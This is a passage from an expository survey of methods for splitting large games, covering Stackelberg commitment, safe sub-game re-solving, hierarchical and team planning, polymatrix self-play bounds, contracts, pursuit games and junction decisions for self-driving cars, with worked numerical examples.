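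The calculation then goes up the tree and back down:

1. At each of the leader's decisions, the solver joins the frontiers of the options, since the leader can mix them.
2. At each of the follower's decisions, it removes any outcome that gives the follower less than another option would under the leader's harshest punishment. It then joins what remains.
3. At the start of the game, it picks the point that is best for the leader, then works downwards to find the promises and threats that produce it.

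In the entry game, the harshest punishment after entry leaves the entrant with −1. Staying out gives the entrant 0, so the incumbent can use the threat of this punishment to keep the entrant out and earn 2.

*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) proves that finding the leader's best commitment takes a reasonable amount of time in games with visible moves, even with chance moves. The method relies on a slightly stronger form of commitment, in which the leader can also send the follower recommendations during play. Without these recommendations, the problem is NP-hard once chance is involved.

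For games too large to search, Ling and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the frontiers, but small errors can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. If the network slightly overestimates what the generous option gives the follower, an even mix is worth slightly less than 0 to the follower, who then leaves. In one of their examples, the leader then gets −10 instead of about 4.5. They prevent this by restricting the network's estimates to promises that the leader can keep. If each estimated frontier is within ε of the one calculated from the frontiers below it, the leader's loss is at most on the order of ε times the depth of the game.

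They tested this on a game with 25 stages and more than a trillion positions, in which the leader can gain only by threatening to throw a tantrum that lowers both players' payoffs by 1. The subgame perfect equilibrium gives the leader 0, while the trained network played almost optimally. In a version where the payoffs changed from stage to stage, the network did worse as the game grew longer, but still much better than a simple rule for using threats.

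### Re-solving for a leader

A leader can also start from a blueprint and re-solve sub-games during play. The game may include hidden moves, and the follower knows the leader will re-solve. *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Ling and Brown, 2021) shows that improving every sub-game for the leader can make the whole strategy worse. In its example, chance picks sub-game A or B with equal probability, and the follower decides whether to enter it. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

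| Sub-game | If the follower stays out | Inside, under the blueprint | Inside, after re-solving | Limit on the follower's payoff inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 | At least 0 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | At most 2 |

Under the blueprint, the follower enters A and stays out of B, so the leader averages (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5. Re-solving raises the leader's payoff by 1 inside each sub-game. But the follower now stays out of A, because entering would give it a negative payoff, and enters B, because entering gives it twice the payoff of staying out. The leader's average falls to (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

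This failure can't happen in a zero-sum game, because any gain to the leader inside the sub-game makes entering it less attractive to the follower, and the follower would switch replies only for that reason. In a general-sum game, the leader may want the follower to enter. The limits therefore have to work in both directions, whereas the zero-sum gadget only stops the opponent's values from rising.

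A change that is harmless in one sub-game can also drive the follower away if the leader makes it in all of them, as with the gifts in Coin Toss, so the limits have to account for re-solving every sub-game.

The method of Ling and Brown first calculates the follower's best reply to the blueprint, then passes limits down from the start of the game to each sub-game. These limits keep the follower's payoff high enough after moves the follower chooses and low enough after moves the follower rejects. For example, suppose a choice can lead to two sub-games, which contribute 2 and 3 to the follower's payoff, and the total must stay at or above 3. The method splits the spare 2 evenly, so the sub-games must contribute at least 1 and 2. The leader then solves whichever sub-game play reaches, subject to its limits. Since the follower has no reason to change the original reply and the blueprint meets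 every limit, the result is never worse for the leader than the blueprint.

Ling and Brown tested the method on a two-stage matrix game, Goofspiel and a general-sum form of Leduc hold'em. In the large games, re-solving gave better results than computing the whole strategy in advance and needed much less computation. Its advantage grew with the size of the game.

### Re-solving with a mediator

Both players can sometimes do better if a trusted mediator coordinates them. In battle of the sexes, a mediator could toss a coin and tell both players to choose A or both to choose B. Each would average 2, compared with 3/4 in the mixed equilibrium, and neither would gain by disobeying. This kind of arrangement is called a *correlated equilibrium*. In a longer game, the mediator can wait until a player reaches a decision before recommending a choice, and can stop advising anyone who disobeys.

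Ling and Fang (2022), in *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*, let the mediator re-solve each sub-game when play gets there. Their result is safe if no recommendation gives a player more reason to disobey than it did under the blueprint, or if it gives no reason at all. The mediator has to meet three sets of constraints in each sub-game:

- Inside the sub-game, disobeying must not become more profitable than the blueprint allowed.
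- A player who has obeyed so far must get at least a certain payoff.
- A player who disobeyed earlier must get at most a certain payoff.

The last two constraints are needed because a player considering disobedience early in the game doesn't yet know which sub-game will follow. Ling and Fang prove that these constraints make the whole plan safe for games with two players and no chance moves. The mediator can also require that the players' total payoff not fall.

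They tested this on a small version of Battleship in which each ship covers one square. Sinking the opponent's ship earns 1, and losing one's own costs 2 or 5, so every sinking lowers the players' combined payoff. Under the blueprint, players chose all moves at random. The table gives the combined payoff from one sub-game, in hundredths of a point.

| Squares and shots | Blueprint, loss of 2 | Re-solved, loss of 2 | Blueprint, loss of 5 | Re-solved, loss of 5 |
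|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 squares, 2 shots | −3.70 | −3.70 | −14.8 | −14.8 |
| 4 squares, 3 shots | −3.13 | −2.95 | −12.5 | −11.4 |
| 5 squares, 3 shots | −1.92 | −1.34 | −7.68 | −4.80 |
| 6 squares, 3 shots | −1.23 | −0.77 | −4.94 | −2.47 |

The largest board had 36 such sub-games, each of which took no more than ten seconds to re-solve. With a loss of 2, re-solving all of them would raise the expected total from about −0.44 to −0.28. The random blueprint and the re-solved plan were both equilibria, so the whole gain came from moving to a better one. A second version of the method handled games whose full plan would not fit in memory.

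### Layers of leaders and followers

In larger organisations, a follower may also lead others. For example, a national government sets a policy, states respond to it, and counties respond to the states. *Solving Structured Hierarchical Games Using Differential Backward Induction* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studies such games when each action is a number, such as the strictness of a distancing rule. Players at each level see what the levels above have chosen. Ordinary backward induction cannot try every action, because there are infinitely many.

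The *differential backward induction* algorithm starts with random actions and improves them in small steps. For each player at the bottom, it calculates how a small change in their action would affect their payoff, and how their best reply would shift if the player above changed their action. It passes the second result to the player above, who adds the direct effect of changing their own action to the indirect effect through the replies below.

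For example, suppose a leader chooses x and a follower then chooses y. The leader's payoff is 2y − x², and the follower's is −(y − x)², so the follower's best reply is y = x. If the leader treats y as fixed, its payoff is highest at x = 0. The follower then also chooses 0, and the leader gets 0. If the leader accounts for the follower's reply, its payoff is 2x − x², which changes at a rate of 2 − 2x as x increases. The algorithm therefore moves towards x = 1, where the leader gets 1.

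The algorithm stops when no player can gain by a small change in strategy. If a player's payoff has a low peak near the starting point and a higher one further away, the algorithm may stop at the low one, so the result need not be a subgame perfect equilibrium. It may also cycle without stopping. Li and colleagues prove that it converges if it starts close enough to a stable point and takes small enough steps.

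In games with randomly generated payoffs, the algorithm reached points where players could gain almost nothing by making small changes, while five earlier methods did not. In models of epidemic policy with up to 50 states, it also left players with less to gain from larger changes than an earlier method did. That method, in which each player repeatedly responds to the others, took up to several orders of magnitude longer. Li and colleagues estimated the gains from larger changes by trying a grid of alternative actions, so they may have missed better ones.

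A player may lead some players while neither leading nor following others. Khan, Lee and colleagues (2026) study teams of robots with this structure in *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations*. Each robot has at most one direct leader, and robots on separate branches of the hierarchy choose simultaneously. An exact solution becomes harder with every level, because the top robot must account for how the second robot's reply depends on the third's, and so on. Their solver simplifies this by approximating each reply as linear near the current plan.

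This approximation is exact if the robots' costs are quadratic and their constraints are linear. In other games, Khan and colleagues prove that the solver converges quickly to a solution of the simplified conditions when the ignored terms are small enough and some other conditions hold. As with differential backward induction, the solution is only local. In a test with three real robots acting as a pursuer, a guard and a target, the solver ran 93 times and averaged 13.6 milliseconds per run, fast enough to control the robots as they moved.

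They also simulated a vehicle merging into a convoy of three. When the first vehicle in the convoy could commit before the merging one, it accelerated and stayed in front. When the two chose simultaneously, it held back and let the merging vehicle go first. The vehicles had the same goals and costs in both cases, so the difference came from whether the convoy vehicle could commit first.

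## Splitting the players into groups

One can also split a game by dividing the players into groups, giving each group its own smaller game and having it play the solution to that game. The groups play at the same time, so what one group should do can depend on what the others do.

This causes trouble even if all players want the same thing. Suppose two team members each choose A or B. The team gets 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, as in the team version of rock-paper-scissors in the first section, so two members who each solve their own problem correctly may both choose B. A member prefers B whenever they expect the other to choose A less than a third of the time. If both start with that expectation, both will choose B and confirm it. Both choosing B remains an equilibrium however high the payoff for both choosing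 A, so there is no limit to how much the team can lose.

A planner who chooses for both members compares the four combinations and picks A for both. But the number of combinations doubles with each new member, so a team of 20 has more than a million. Splitting the team into groups avoids comparing them all, but only some splits give the same result as the planner.

### A chain of command

Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) proved in *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* that a team can decide one player at a time without any loss if its members share information in a strict order. They study teams with one shared payoff, whose members make private observations of a hidden situation. Under *hierarchical information sharing*, each superior immediately learns everything their subordinate has seen and done, so the player at the top knows everything that any player knows. A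 line of self-driving vehicles can work this way if each vehicle passes its data to the one behind it.

At each stage, a planner has to give every player a rule that covers everything the player may have observed. Suppose a junior player has observed nothing, a senior player has made one of ten possible observations, and both must choose A or B. The senior has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules and the junior has two, so there are 2,048 pairs of rules to compare. Peralez and colleagues replace this comparison with a sequence of small decisions:

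1. For each action by the junior and each observation by the senior, the planner finds the senior's best action. This takes 20 separate choices between A and B.
2. For each action by the junior, the planner averages the resulting payoffs over the senior's observations.
3. The planner gives the junior the action with the higher average.

In the opening example, choosing A is worth 10 for the junior because the senior would reply with A, while choosing B is worth only 5, so the planner never gets stuck at B. Now suppose that A fails 60% of the time, in which case the team gets 0 if both players choose it, and that only the senior can see when it fails. On average, the junior's choice of A is now worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, while B is still worth 5, so B becomes the team's best choice.

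The senior doesn't have to see the junior's current action, because the senior knows the junior's rule and everything the junior has observed. Without this knowledge, the senior's best action would depend on what the junior does after several different observations, and the planner would have to choose all those actions together. The method also needs a shared payoff, so that the planner can maximise over one player at a time and still find the best combination.

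Theorem 2.2 of Peralez and colleagues states that this procedure gives an optimal joint rule for a single stage, with any number of players, if the plan for later stages is fixed. To plan the whole game, their program also has to find good later plans for every probability distribution over hidden situations and histories that may arise. It does this for a finite sample of distributions, so the total reward may fall short of the optimum by up to

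2cδ (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + ℓγ^(ℓ−1))

- c is the largest size of the reward at any stage.
- δ is the largest distance from a distribution that can arise to the nearest one in the sample.
- γ is the discount factor.
- ℓ is the number of stages.

With 30 stages and γ close to 1, the sum in brackets is about 465. Even a δ of 0.01 then allows an error of up to 9.3c, while the total reward is at most 30c.

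The method made much larger teams manageable in practice. The table compares it with an earlier planner that uses integer programming to search for the best joint rule. All runs had 30 stages and a 30-minute time limit.

| Test problem | Players | New planner: seconds per update | New planner: total reward | Earlier planner: seconds per update | Earlier planner: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
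| Tiger | 2 | 0.18 | 112.50 | 1.63 | 91.81 |
| Grid | 2 | 0.61 | 24.44 | 1,329.33 | 24.33 |
| Recycling | 4 | 0.19 | 310.07 | 835.96 | 283.05 |
| Recycling | 8 | 138.28 | 600.00 | Out of time | Out of time |
| Shared channel | 10 | 139.82 | 27.75 | Out of time | Out of time |

These rewards have not been proven optimal. In some of the smallest problems, a version that tried every joint rule reached the same reward as the new planner, but Peralez and colleagues had no such check for the larger teams. In the three-player channel problem, a simple learning method scored slightly more than the planner, 23.27 to 23.24, though the difference may be due to chance. Large problems also remain difficult because the number of situations to consider can grow exponentially with the number of players and stages. One update for a six-player Tiger team took 913 seconds.

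### Sub-teams that act together

Few teams have a complete chain of command, but some fall into groups that hardly affect each other. In *Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the members of each sub-team choose in turn, with each member seeing the earlier choices. Each sub-team can therefore coordinate fully, while the sub-teams choose independently of each other.

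This split works well if the shared reward is close to a sum of parts that each depend on only one sub-team's actions. The probabilities of what happens next must be close to such a sum too. Let ε_r be the largest error of the sum for the reward and ε_P the largest error for the probabilities. Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues states that a standard learning method, which improves the strategy in small steps, will find a strategy whose total reward is within

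ε + 2K (ε_r / (1 − γ) + γ |S| ε_P / (1 − γ)²)

of the best possible. Here K is the number of sub-teams, |S| is the number of situations the game can be in, and ε can be as small as one likes if learning runs long enough. The theorem assumes that every situation can arise under any strategy and that the program can calculate each learning step exactly.

If the two members in the opening example form separate sub-teams, the closest sum gives 6.25 for both choosing A, 1.25 for both choosing B and 3.75 for a mismatch, each wrong by 3.75. With one stage and two sub-teams, the bound is 2 × 2 × 3.75 = 15, which is more than the team could lose, so the theorem doesn't rule out the bad equilibrium. If both members are in one sub-team, the error is 0 and the team learns to choose A. Suppose two such pairs play side by side, and a weak link between them changes the total payoff by at most 0.1. With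 each pair as a sub-team, the loss is at most 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, compared with a best total of about 20.

Larger sub-teams reduce the error but take longer to train. The number of learning steps the theorem requires grows with the square of a number that depends on the sizes of the sub-teams. For five agents, this number is 31 if they form one team, 10 if they split into a pair and a group of three, and 5 if each acts alone.

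Chen and colleagues tested the theorem on a coordination game small enough that they could compare the results with the true optimum. With five agents, a single team and a split into groups of one and four came closest to the optimum. Groups of two and three did worse, and five separate agents did worst. With three agents, however, groups of one and two did slightly worse than three separate agents, even though the split's errors were smaller.

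The bound is far too loose to predict these losses. For the split into groups of one and four players, the game has 32 situations and ε_P is about 0.34. If γ were 0.9, the bound's last term alone would be about 3,900, but the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward could not exceed 10.

One reason is that the condition on probabilities is stricter than it sounds. This game doesn't meet it exactly, even though each agent's action affects only that agent's own next state, because the probability of a joint result is the product of the agents' probabilities, not their sum. With two agents, the best possible sum is wrong by 0.2025, and Chen and colleagues measured an error of 0.204.

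They also built a method that regroups agents during play by how close together they are. It achieved higher rewards than fixed or random groupings in a game with 15 predators, where a single fully coordinated team did worst. The comparison shows that smaller groups can be easier to train, but it doesn't measure how far any method was from the optimum.

### Workers under an orchestrator

Many systems built from language models use one model, the orchestrator, to divide a task among several workers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, model the value of the finished work as the sum of the values of the workers' parts, plus a term for each pair of parts that interact. Two pieces of a program might interact because they use the same variable, for example. Let κ be the largest size of any pair term, and d_max the largest number of other parts that any one part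 interacts with. Their Lemma 1 concerns the quantity

η = 2 · d_max · κ

When a worker changes one part, at most d_max pair terms change, each by at most 2κ. The change in the whole's value therefore differs from the change in that part's value by at most η. If a worker improves a part by more than η, the whole improves too. Workers who make only such changes eventually stop, and then none can improve their part by more than η.

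Suppose there are four workers, each part interacts with two others, and κ is 0.1. Then η is 0.4, so the four parts together may be worth up to 1.6 less than if each were the best possible. The four pair terms can subtract another 0.4, for a total of 2, which matches the paper's general bound of (5/2) · N · d_max · κ for N workers. The pair terms could also add up to 0.4 to the best possible result, so the loss compared with the true optimum for this division of the task is at most 2.4.

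The parts of the opening example interact strongly. Its κ is at least 3.75, so η is at least 7.5, and every combination of choices, including a mismatch, counts as an approximate equilibrium.

The result shows little about strategy, because each worker's payoff leaves out the pair terms. The workers don't affect each other's payoffs, so each can optimize their own part alone. As with the levels of the Game-theoretic Utility Tree, every part can be solved perfectly while the combined solution falls short of the best one. How far short depends on κ, which the paper doesn't report for its test tasks.

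One of those tasks, Resource Contest, does have a known optimum. In this game, workers test hidden capacity limits and the orchestrator divides a budget among them. The system earned between 98.5% and 99.5% of the highest possible reward in three versions of the game. A simple trial-and-error rule earned between 94% and 98%, so there was little room to improve.

For software repair, the only comparison is with other systems. On 500 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming issues, two coordinated workers solved 72.2%, seven problems more than the 70.8% published for a single worker with the same language model. A version that saved every lesson the workers wrote down, without first testing whether it helped, solved only 58.4%. Dividing the work can therefore give worse results than leaving it to one worker.

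### Sums of two-player games

Pairs can also serve as the groups when players compete. In a *polymatrix game*, each player makes one choice, uses it in separate two-player games against several others, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The three-way version of rock-paper-scissors in the first section is an example. MacQueen and Wright's *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* studies how well a strategy that a program learned by playing against itself will do against new opponents in such games, when the payoffs in each pairing add up to a constant.

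*Vulnerability* measures how much a player can lose, compared with the payoff in training, if the other players switch to the strategies that are worst for that player. A strategy with low vulnerability is reliable but not necessarily optimal, because another strategy might still earn more.

An equilibrium of the whole game can be very vulnerable. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack either of the other players. A player who attacks player 0 wins 1 from them if they relax and nothing if they defend. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 wins 1 from player 2, and the same holds with their roles reversed. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, neither wins anything.

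Suppose player 0 relaxes and the other two attack each other. Everyone gets 0. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, player 1 would win 1 from player 0 but lose 1 to player 2, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, player 0 loses 2. Checking only for an equilibrium of the whole game misses this danger. The strategies are not an equilibrium of the pairings taken separately, because in the game between players 0 and 1, player 1 would gain by attacking.

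A game has *subgame stability* if this can happen only to a small extent. More exactly, in every equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than γ in any single pairing by changing strategy there. (Here γ is not a discount factor.) By Theorem 4.6, a player's vulnerability is then at most γ times the number of that player's pairings. This is because each opponent can harm the player separately, and the player loses only what the opponent gains, since the payoffs in a pairing add up to a constant. In the example, γ is at least 1 and player 0 has two pairings, so the bound is at least 2, which is the actual loss.

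Most games are not exact sums of pairings. Theorem 4.9 covers a game with n players whose payoffs differ from such a sum by at most δ. If the approximating game is stable enough, vulnerability is at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ

MacQueen and Wright applied a version of this theorem to three-player Leduc hold'em. They trained strategies with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, and looked for a sum of two-player games that matched the payoffs of those strategies. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026. The bounds were about 2.5 times the losses they measured when strategies from different training runs played each other.

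The measurements cover only opponents trained in the same way, not every strategy an opponent could use. They help explain why self-play works well in poker with more than two players, even though it has no general guarantee there. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that skilled Texas hold'em players also stay in a part of the game that is close to a sum of pairings, but that game is too large to check directly. In a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, both δ and γ were much higher, and strategies from self-play did badly with new partners.

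### Contracts between team members

One can specify in advance what each player must deliver, instead of relying on weak links between players. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) does this for teams whose members have different abilities. In its main example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze and must press coloured plates that open gates, so that the king can reach a throne.

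The team starts from a diagram of the events that complete the task and the orders in which they may happen. Each event becomes a *contract*, which states how reliably an agent must bring the event about, how long the agent may take and which event may follow. Theorem 3.5 proves that the diagram can be split into small trackers, one for each event, without losing information about the task. Each tracker records only whether its event may be needed later, is possible now or is no longer needed.

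If two sets of agents fulfil their contracts, together they fulfil the combined contract (Proposition 3.11). The assignments must be compatible, so the knight cannot be responsible for two plates that the team has to hold down at the same time. Each contract's success probability holds even from the worst position where the agent might have to start, so the probabilities of successive events can be multiplied. A plan with six events that each succeed with probability at least 0.99 succeeds with probability at least 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94.

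This simple result depends on strong conditions. Only one event can be in progress at a time, waiting agents must not interfere with the one acting, and someone has to supply a correct diagram of the task. The guarantee covers the probability of success but not how long the plan takes. In the opening example, contracts could prevent a mismatch, but two members who had both agreed to deliver B would fulfil their contracts and still earn only 5.

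Klukas and Neary's program decides which agent takes each contract while the agents are still learning. In the maze, after about 0.94 million training steps, the king completed the first event only 1% of the time. The program then switched to another route and reassigned several events. After 2.75 million steps, every event on the new route had an estimated success rate of at least 98%. These rates are averages from test runs, so the success rate from the worst starting position could be lower.

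In three other cooperative grid games, the contract teams completed every final test, with five training runs for each game. Comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train, but the contract teams sometimes needed more moves to finish because their members acted one at a time. Klukas and Neary did not compare the contract teams with the fastest possible plan.

### Adding up small pursuit games

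Even without a guarantee, the solutions of small games can be useful estimates. Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs*, study pursuers who try to catch evaders on a network before the evaders reach an exit. They solve every game with one evader and either one or two pursuers. In a larger game, their program adds up the values of these small games for each way of dividing the players into such groups, and chooses the division with the highest total. Three pursuers and two evaders, for example, can be divided in six ways. The program chooses again after every move.

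The sum can be wrong because it leaves out cooperation between groups. Suppose an evader runs to one of two exits and a guard blocks one of them. A catch is worth 1 for the guards and an escape is worth −1. A single guard catches the evader half the time, so the game is worth 0. Two guards can block both exits, which makes the game worth 1, but the values of two one-guard games add up to 0.

Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested a program that searches up to four moves ahead. It considers moves by the whole team and uses the small games to suggest moves and evaluate the positions at the end of the search. The table gives the pursuers' score against the fixed evader route that was worst for them. The ranges cover two versions of the search.

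| Network | Small games alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Easy grid | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Hard grid | 0.06 | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Scotland Yard board | 0.27 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Atlanta | 0.47 | 0.87 to 0.94 |

Without groups of two pursuers, the score of one version of the search on the Scotland Yard board fell from 0.73 to 0.15.

These tests had only one evader, so all the small games shared that evader, and the sum could count the same capture more than once. This makes them a hard test for the simple sum, which might do better with several evaders who are far apart. The teams that used search also did not always score higher. On the hard grid, against an evader that used one version of the search, the small games alone scored 0.15, while the two searching teams scored 0.07 and 0.11.

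None of these scores measures the distance from an equilibrium of the full game, because an evader on a fixed route cannot react to the pursuers and a searching evader may miss the best reply. The full game on the Scotland Yard board has about 14 billion positions, and solving just the games with two pursuers and one evader took six and a half hours.

### Taking the most cautious answer

A self-driving car at a busy junction has to combine several small games into a single decision. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) first identify the road users whose paths cross the car's, then those whose paths cross theirs. This forms a network that branches out from the car. If two branches share no road users, the car solves them as separate games, and it drives on only if "go" is its solution in every game. With six players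 who each choose "go" or "yield", a single game has 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Splitting it into two games with three players and one with two, with the car playing in all three, reduces this to 8 + 8 + 4 = 20.

The solutions to the separate games may not form an equilibrium when combined. Suppose that in the first game the car goes and vehicle 2 waits, while in the second game the car yields and vehicle 3 goes. The car takes the cautious option and yields. If vehicle 2 still follows the first solution, it waits for a car that isn't moving. The combined choices are safe, but they are not an equilibrium because vehicle 2 would do better to go.

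Liu and colleagues prove that the car's decision is safe if the payoffs make every equilibrium decision in a game safe for the interactions in that game. They therefore assume much of what they conclude. The choice of payoffs also mattered in one simulation, where a car whose payoff reflected only the right of way crashed into a vehicle that ignored the right of way. When Liu and colleagues added a payoff for safety, the car stopped in time.

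They also show that a finer split can make the car too cautious. In a scene with three vehicles, the car had arrived after vehicle 2, but vehicle 2 had to wait for vehicle 3. When the car played a separate game with each vehicle, it yielded to vehicle 2. In a game with all three, the solution was for the car to go, because vehicle 2 was not about to move. Since this game included everyone, the solution was an equilibrium of the whole game, which the pairwise split had missed. If every vehicle used the pairwise method, they might all yield to each other and none would move.

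In simulations with nine or ten vehicles, the car made safe decisions in less than 10 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues did not solve each of these larger scenes as a single game, so the simulations do not show how often the car waited unnecessarily.
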